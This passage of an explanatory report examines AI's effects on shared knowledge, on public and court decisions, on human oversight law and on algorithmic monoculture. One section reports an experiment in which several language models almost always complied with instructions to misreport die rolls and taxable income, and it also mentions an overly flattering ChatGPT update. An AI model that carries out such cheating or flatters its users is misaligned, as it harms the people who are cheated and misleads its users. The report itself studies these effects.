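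The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote, found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost readers relative to other articles. They may also have received fewer edits, but the researchers called that result inconclusive. In their paper on knowledge collapse, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite the study more confidently, as evidence that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia.

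*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found slight falls in views of some scientific subjects from 2024, and falls in views of the German, French and especially Spanish editions. But general knowledge in the model depends on whether people keep contributing. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes mixed evidence on this, with language models making it easier for new editors to start but raising the standard their contributions have to meet.

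A fall in public questions may also mean that the same reasoning has moved to private chats and company wikis, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. Shared knowledge could still suffer, because a solution in a private chat helps nobody else unless its owner publishes it or an AI company trains on it. But the number of public posts doesn't measure how much people are learning. No study has tracked general knowledge in a field from before AI to after its arrival and shown a decline.

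In Kallel and El Louadi's version of the theory, AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, because the AI draws on what people share. This decline does not occur in the original model, where the AI's precision stays constant. In programming, AI systems have so far improved greatly even as Stack Overflow has declined. But developers can train these systems on code that a computer tests automatically, so programming may be a poor guide to fields where mistakes take years to show up.

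### One AI system or several local ones

Even if people keep learning, an AI system can give some of them too much influence over what everyone believes. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, each person starts with one independent piece of evidence about an unknown number, and the best answer is the simple average of all the evidence. But people update their beliefs only by repeatedly moving them towards a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. They end up agreeing, but usually not on the best answer, and the "learning gap" is the size of their error.

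An AI system then joins the conversation. It combines people's beliefs into a single answer, people move part of the way towards that answer, and the AI learns from their new beliefs. In each round,

new AI answer = ρ × old AI answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

new personal belief = (1 − β) × average of the people she listens to + β × AI answer

The weights in the first equation reflect whose views appear most in the AI's training data. A higher ρ means the AI updates more slowly, and β is how much a person relies on the AI.

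Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group, and two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. The majority's evidence should count for 67% of the final belief, but without AI it counts for 78%, because members of the majority mostly hear from one another. Suppose an AI is then added that gives the majority exactly its fair weight. The paper's formula gives the following results for an AI that updates quickly (ρ = 0.1) and one that updates slowly (ρ = 0.9).

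| Who relies on the AI | Majority's influence, fast updating | Majority's influence, slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally (β = 0.5) | 69% | 67% |
| Mostly the minority (β = 0.9, against 0.1 for the majority) | 83% | 74% |

When everyone relies on the AI equally, it nearly removes the bias. When mostly the minority relies on it, the fast AI makes the bias worse than having no AI, even though its training weights are fair. Members of the minority adopt its answers and give up their own evidence, so each update includes less of that evidence. The slow AI still reflects what the minority believed at the start.

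Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this. A designer seldom knows how divided a society is or who will rely on the AI, so the researchers look for training weights that would reduce the learning gap across a range of possibilities. Essentially no such weights exist if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, but some do if it updates more slowly. The range in the proof extends to extremely divided societies. With a majority twice the size of the minority, it includes cases where people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups.

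The researchers also compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose people in a fishing town know about fish stocks and people in a hospital town know about infections. Each town has a local aggregator, such as a newspaper or a specialised AI, that learns only from the people who know its subject. In the model, society always learns more with these local aggregators than with none. If a single global AI replaces them, society learns less about at least one of the two subjects, because the AI has to give more weight to the fishing town to do well on fish stocks and to the hospital town to do well on infections.

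This result depends on defining a single AI as one that gives each source the same weight on every subject. A real language model could learn to rely on fishing crews for fish and nurses for infections, and would then work much like two local aggregators in one product. The result also assumes that each local aggregator already draws on the right sources, and identifying them may be the hardest part. So the result is a better argument against keeping each source's weight the same across subjects than against having one large AI system. Shared errors across organisations are a separate reason to worry about relying on a single system.

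## What changes when public bodies, courts and companies decide with AI?

People who are refused a government benefit can't apply elsewhere, as they could if a bank refused them a loan. This is partly why public bodies usually have to give reasons for their decisions and allow appeals. When an agency adopts AI, many laws try to preserve these protections by requiring human oversight, which means that a person has the duty and the practical ability to understand, check and overrule the system's output. How much an official can check depends largely on how the agency organises her work.

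### One claim, from intake to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker called Dana loses half her shifts and claims help with her rent. An AI system reads her payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreement and fills in a form for the official. Dana's last payslip includes a one-off £900 payment for unused holiday, which the system records as part of her normal monthly wage. An official typing in the figures could have made the same mistake, but would at least have looked at the payslip. With the AI system, the error remains unless someone has a reason to check the payslip.

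The system then recommends refusing the claim because Dana's income is over the limit. The official only has to approve the refusal already on her screen. Without the recommendation, the claim would have stayed open until she formed a view.

She may also have less time, because agencies often buy such systems to clear a backlog. Suppose she works seven and a half hours a day and has a daily target of 100 claims. Approving a recommendation takes her three minutes. Overruling one takes 25, because she has to reread the file and justify her disagreement to a manager. She can then overrule only six recommendations a day and still meet her target. If the system gets ten of the 100 claims wrong, she can't correct them all, even if she spots every error. The agency could make her justify agreement just as thoroughly, but then she would decide only 18 claims a day.

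Next, Dana gets a letter with written reasons, which the official or a language model drafts after the decision. "Your income is above the limit" is a proper legal reason, and the official may sincerely believe it, but the misread payslip decided the case. If the letter gives only a total, Dana may conclude that the rules are harsh and give up, whereas if it lists the £900 as monthly pay, she can see the mistake at once. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a general description of the rules or a complicated formula is not enough.

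If Dana appeals, a second official reviews the case. If that official starts from the same form and recommendation, they may do little more than approve the recommendation again. Appeals are also a poor guide to how often the system is wrong. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and half of those win, the agency learns of only 5% of its wrongful refusals. It learns of even fewer of the claims it wrongly pays, because people rarely appeal when they receive too much.

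### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Several of these steps failed together in two public scandals. Both involved much simpler automation than today's AI systems, and many of the worst failures were decisions by ministers, officials and judges.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which was neither accurate nor lawful as the government used it. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, but benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight.

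Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She reported everything correctly, but the average makes it look as though she concealed A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she claimed. The scheme left people in her position to prove that their reports were correct, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, it used the average to calculate a debt.

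Robodebt's automation followed fixed rules and had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to the inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records, and the inquiry considered removing this human check a key factor in the harm, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reported. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

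People in government had warnings about Robodebt from the start, so the scheme's survival can't be blamed on a computer. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* describes how the social services department repeatedly raised the need for new legislation in early 2015. The inquiry found that the proposal that went to the cabinet was misleading. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme carried on even though a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases. The government did not challenge those rulings at a higher level, where a defeat would have been public and harder to ignore, so each successful appeal helped one person without ending the use of income averaging.

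In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. A parent could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

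A statistical model scored applications for risk, and civil servants then carried out extra checks on the parents it selected. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents with a foreign background were on average up to twice as likely as others to be selected for checks or enforcement (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the civil servants were not told why the model had given someone a high score. They could look for mistakes in a parent's paperwork, but they couldn't tell whether the score was justified.

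Selective checking can also make a bias look justified. Suppose two groups of parents make mistakes equally often, but officials check one group twice as often. The officials will find twice as many mistakes per parent in that group. Anyone who forgets to divide by the number of checks will conclude that the group is riskier and check it even more.

The tax authority, not the model, applied the rule that a small mistake should cost a family its entire benefit, and the highest administrative court upheld that rule for years. A second parliamentary inquiry, summarised in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), held all three branches of the state responsible. It found that the cabinet and parliament had failed citizens, agencies had acted unlawfully and the courts had offered no protection.

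Robodebt took officials out of the process and did great harm, which suggests that human oversight matters. The Dutch case suggests that oversight alone is not enough, because the authority kept officials in the process and they applied a harsh policy to the people the model selected.

### False citations and withdrawn reports

Official decisions that rely on language models can fail in a different way, because the models can invent evidence that looks real. Courts have seen this most often, because legal arguments depend on earlier cases and a model can make up a plausible case name, date and quotation.

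In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 legal authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court warned lawyers that misuse of AI could lead to contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

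Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations or other serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both judges said their offices had released the drafts before the usual checks. Such errors are more worrying in a ruling than in a lawyer's filing, because a ruling takes effect as soon as the court issues it, while an opponent and a judge will normally read a filing before it affects anyone.

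By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court cases around the world involving material that AI had invented. His list can't show how common the problem is, because it leaves out undetected errors and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Invented citations are also easier to catch than most AI errors, such as wrong summaries of real cases, because anyone can look up whether a case exists.

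In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte and the government department both said the findings and recommendations still held. They may, but the false references make it hard for readers to tell whether a finding was based on evidence or had references added afterwards.

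Some public services have used AI with good results. The clearest evidence comes from Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and her colleagues at Lund University randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this standard procedure or one in which an AI system scored the images first. Two radiologists then read the images with the highest scores and one read the rest, aided by the AI's marks.

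| MASAI trial | Standard reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Radiologists' work fell by 44%, and they found more cancers. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm, so the last row, which the team published in early 2026, is important. Cancers that appear between screenings are often ones that radiologists missed, and the AI group had no more of them than the other group. The AI system determined how much human attention each image received, not whether a woman had cancer, and the programme could check the results against later diagnoses. An agency that handles benefit claims rarely has such a clear way to check whether it was right.

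Agencies have often relied on staff to estimate how much time AI saves them. In a British government trial published in 2025, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that time savings made staff more productive. The second result is more informative because people often overestimate how much time AI saves them.

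### Asking a machine to cheat

The failures described so far were mostly mistakes, but delegation can also make deliberate wrongdoing easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Always reporting a 6 would earn 60 cents, while honest reports would earn 35 cents on average.

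In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways. One group wrote rules specifying what the machine should report for each roll. Another chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls, and how | Share of people who were honest |
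|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could either report the rolls themselves or delegate to a machine. About half delegated, and the rates among them were almost the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without spelling out the dishonest act. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing the lie, but turning a dial towards profit feels more like stating a preference.

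The 15% figure may overstate how much people cheated, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, and some people may have chosen the middle of the dial as a reasonable compromise without thinking of it as a lie. The results held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured dishonesty on a continuous scale, so such compromises probably don't explain the whole difference. The stakes were also tiny, and nobody lost anything they would notice.

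In another experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for a language model or another person. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and participants did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from people. When the instructions requested full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, whereas many of the human agents reported the rolls honestly, even though they would have earned more by following the instructions.

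Köbis and colleagues repeated this with a tax task, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, participants instructed machines to declare 82.9% of income and people to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. The models complied with about 95% on the die rolls and 60% on the taxes.

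A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop most of the models from cheating. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions worked best, but this is impractical for an organisation that can't foresee every form of cheating. All four models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

The distinction between rules and goals also matters in organisations, although the experiments involved individuals earning cents. A manager might refuse to write a rule that rejects valid insurance claims and still tell an AI system to reduce payouts by 10%. The system could meet that target by rejecting valid claims, even though she never ordered it to. The employee who might once have objected is no longer involved. However, instructions to a machine may leave a better record than a conversation between colleagues, which could make such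 conduct easier to prove.

### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the public often blames the person closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

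Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators wrongly shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through a valve that had jammed open. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had the wrong information and no direct display of the water level. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the filter where the accident began.

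Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If handing over control at a bad moment counts as correct operation, any failure in the handover is by definition the pilot's.

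Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the woman, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car drive itself, was looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

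Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its manufacturer, which faced numerous lawsuits. Elish suggests this was because investigators had already traced the fault to the software by the time the accidents became widely known, and because the operators could not have seen that anything was wrong. So operators probably face the greatest risk of blame after a sudden, public accident in which they appear to have had a chance to intervene.

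An operator in a moral crumple zone can still fairly be held partly responsible. The Uber driver could have watched the road, and a solicitor can look up a case in minutes. But the official who refused Dana's claim had three minutes, a target of 100 claims and a form that was already wrong. Her signature makes it look as though she decided, but the agency set the conditions that made a mistake likely. A fair way to assign blame would be to ask how much time, information and authority each person had to prevent the error.

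### What the law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents or where a law authorises it. In the first two cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene, put their own case and contest the decision. In the third, the law must include suitable safeguards.

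The word "solely" is a weakness, because an organisation could escape the rule by having someone approve each decision without reading it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice partly closed this gap. It ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score on which lenders relied heavily, even if a bank employee signed off at the end. European regulators have also advised that oversight counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

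The EU's AI Act specifies what people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do. These systems include many of those used in hiring and in deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

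These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before the deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agency that adopts a benefits system today still has to comply with the GDPR, but Article 14 cannot apply to it for more than a year.

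California's new law covers a narrower set of decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer may not use the result if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and, if the employee asks, describe the data it used.

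The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and courts will have to work out where the duty begins. The law is also weaker than earlier proposals. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Legislators also removed a worker's right to sue for damages under the new law (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce it instead, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A court could order other remedies as well, but if the penalty were the only one, an employer would save money by skipping a careful review that takes $100 of a manager's time if it expected to be caught less than one time in five.

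Corroboration is also a weaker test than a fresh decision. Suppose software gives an employee a low productivity score because it didn't record the weeks she spent training a new colleague. A reviewer who checks the score against the software's own data will find that they match. The reviewer would have to talk to the employee or her supervisor to discover the mistake, which the law permits but doesn't require.

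There is clearly some demand for such rules. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* mentions complaints by Meta employees that, in choosing whom to make redundant, biased AI tools had disproportionately picked people who had taken medical leave. It also cites a report that one in four managers use AI to help decide whom to cut "often or all the time". Neither the allegations nor the survey answers show how much AI influenced the final choice. California's new legislation also bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI.

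### Can people do what the law asks of them?

All of these laws rest on the assumption that people can oversee an AI system when the law requires it. Green (2022) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this assumption is mostly false. He examined 41 documents from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that an official be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required that human involvement be "meaningful". He found little evidence that people could reliably provide the oversight these policies called for.

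His second, more original criticism is that requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Suppose officials working alone get 6% of claims wrong, and an AI system gets 10% wrong. No sensible agency would adopt the system without oversight. But if the agency assumes that officials will catch 60% of the system's errors, it expects an error rate of 4% and goes ahead. If they catch only 30%, the error rate is 7%, and claimants are worse off than before. The agency can still blame the official who approved each decision, so Green's argument also explains why organisations might want a moral crumple zone.

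Recent experiments give his first criticism some support. The physicians in Pakistan who did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. Knowing about a bias may therefore not be enough to resist it, which casts doubt on the part of Article 14 on automation bias. Policymakers have nonetheless kept turning to human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in current American proposals, including the White House's national framework for AI.

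One of several good replies to Green is that imperfect oversight can still be worthwhile. An official who catches 30% of wrongful refusals spares many families hardship. Her review is worth having as long as she doesn't overturn too many correct decisions and the agency doesn't count on her to catch more. Green's evidence is therefore compatible with adding oversight to a good system, though it counts against relying on oversight to justify a bad one.

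An official also does more than find errors. She can listen to Dana, notice that a rule produces an absurd result in Dana's case and explain her decision to a tribunal. People may reasonably want this even if it doesn't change the error rate. Green accepts that some decisions need individual human judgement, which is partly why he doesn't want governments to rely on algorithms alone. But an official with three minutes per claim can't exercise that judgement, so this is an argument for keeping officials and giving them more time.

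The laws have also improved since Green wrote. Article 14 places duties on the developer as well as on the person overseeing the system, and Article 26 requires the organisation to give that person training and authority. Green could reply that these are still promises about what the person will be able to do, and that nobody has to show she can do it.

He would put that burden on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic body had approved it. If the algorithm was unreliable or violated basic rights, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

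This would have been a serious obstacle for Robodebt, because its sponsors would have had to publish evidence that income averaging worked. But Green's proposal relies on institutions that can also fail. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal, and the Dutch parliament shared responsibility for the harsh policy against fraud. A majority may be willing to approve an unfair system if it mainly affects people the majority distrusts. Public evidence would make such a decision harder to defend, but courts would still have to protect individuals from it.

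Neither Article 14 nor SB 947 requires an organisation to publish how often its reviewers overrule the system. Even if organisations published this rate, a figure of 1% could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers are not reading the files. To find out which, an independent person would have to decide a random sample of the cases again without seeing the system's recommendations.

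## What happens when many organisations depend on the same few systems?

An organisation that carefully measures its own AI system's errors can still miss the danger of its competitors using the same system. Every organisation that uses it may make the same mistake about a person, and they all lose the system at once if it stops working. Shared errors and shared interruptions need separate remedies, because a backup that keeps the work going may repeat the original system's mistakes.

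### Five lenders and one applicant

Suppose a sound applicant asks five lenders for a loan, and each lender wrongly rejects 5% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 1 in 3.2 million (0.05⁵). If they all use one model that gives them the same answer, the chance is 1 in 20.

The total number of wrongful rejections is the same either way. With independent lenders, about 23% of sound applicants get at least one wrongful rejection, but almost all of them can borrow elsewhere. With the shared model, 95% get none and 5% can't borrow from anyone. Each lender has a 5% error rate in both cases, so no lender could detect the difference from its own records.

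Real lenders were never fully independent, because they consult similar credit files and distrust the same gaps in them. If one sound applicant in ten has an unusual record, and each lender wrongly rejects 41% of these applicants and 1% of the rest, each lender's overall rate of wrongful rejection is still 5%. But all five lenders would reject about one sound applicant in 860. A shared model would make complete exclusion about 43 times as common as it is with these more realistic lenders, compared with 160,000 times as common as with fully independent ones.

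When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field contains the same variety.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can leave some people unlucky everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can also make decisions worse on average, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than each organisation's own judgement. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

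An invented example, based on one of the paper's models of imperfect rankings, shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to any employer. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60% of the time.

| Who uses the algorithm | Average value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 62.1 |
| One firm | 63.8 for that firm, 61.4 for the other |
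| Both firms | 61.8 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and both end up with slightly worse hires on average than before. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If the firms rank candidates separately, the second hire is worth 52.7 on average, because the second firm sometimes finds a strong candidate the first firm missed. If they share a ranking, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 50. The first hire improves from 71.4 to 73.6, which is less than the second firm loses.

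Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, however accurate two firms' own rankings of job candidates are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though their combined results would be worse. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The other is that a firm that hires after another must do better when the other firm used a less accurate ranking. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

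The losses can be very small. In the example, both firms adopt the algorithm and lose by it only if it puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both gain. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's illustrations, the loss is about 4% in one case and 0.2% in another, and in one standard model of rankings, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in another model of hiring and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to threaten overall welfare seriously. The theorem therefore shows that a more accurate algorithm need not improve decisions overall, but it is weak evidence that the harm is large. The people whom every employer or lender rejects are a stronger reason for concern.

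### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to avoid monoculture, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

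Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing overstates how closely their errors are linked, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost everyone. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models appear to share an error when both were right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline that accounts for how often other models choose the same wrong answer to that question.

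Asking several models and taking the majority's answer is less useful when the models make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

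*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier research that put the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts would reduce the variance of their errors by only about 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2. The comparison with human forecasters may be unfair, because the human figures come from other questions and an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

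Using one AI system to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

They also simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 firms had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.3%.

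Monoculture looked better when the simulation limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job. With a single shared model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the favoured ones received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of having time to apply widely. When firms ranked people at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. Firms did best with the latest models, which were more accurate even though their errors were more alike.

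### Do people who use AI produce more similar work?

AI advice can also make people's writing and ideas more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people judged AI-assisted stories more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found the same with ideas that people generated using ChatGPT. As in the hiring model, each person can gain from a shared source while the group loses variety.

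*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites similar results for argumentative essays. It also cites an analysis by Sourati and co-authors of 880,000 texts, which found that language models left the core content of a text unchanged but made the writing simpler and more uniform. A more uniform style is a smaller loss than a narrower range of ideas, and it may be no loss in a routine letter.

The largest figures probably exaggerate how much AI help reduces variety in writing. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. But they compared people with a model working alone, as does most research on the subject, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026). People who write with AI can reject its suggestions or accept only its grammar corrections.

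The effect of AI on the variety of people's work seems to depend heavily on which part of the work they hand over. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), participants wrote metaphors with different kinds of AI help. The collection became less varied when the AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied the ideas and the AI polished the wording. The researchers also suggest that people writing in a second language could work with the AI in their native language to preserve variety. A company that wants new product ideas might therefore do better to collect its employees' suggestions before anyone asks a chatbot.

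### Correcting a shared mistake

A developer that fixes a shared system fixes it for everyone at once, although a fault also reaches everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human advisers.

Human decision-makers share faults too. Loan officers may have learned from the same manual or share a prejudice about a neighbourhood. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that any highly correlated evaluations, including human ones, will overlook the same good candidates. One carefully audited model could be fairer than hundreds of officers with the same prejudice.

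But somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it, and a shared model can keep the evidence from being created. If four lenders reject an applicant but a fifth lends to her and she repays, her record shows that the four were probably wrong. If all five use the same model and it rejects her, she has no loan to repay and no such record exists. Lenders could recover some of this evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject, though some of those loans would go bad.

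Auditors would also have to look beyond individual firms. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that few studies have examined what happens when several firms share one. An auditor could confirm a single lender's 5% error rate without learning that its competitors had rejected the same people. Variety can also help preserve knowledge, as in the model where society learned more from several local AI systems than from a single global one.

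### When the system stops working

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages on the same morning in the United States. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) noted that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, also had problems, which prompted speculation about a common cause. Downdetector, which tracks outages, received more than 74,000 user reports about ChatGPT. According to Republic World's *Global AI Blackout*, most of Anthropic's models recovered while Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still produced errors, so some users could continue by switching models.

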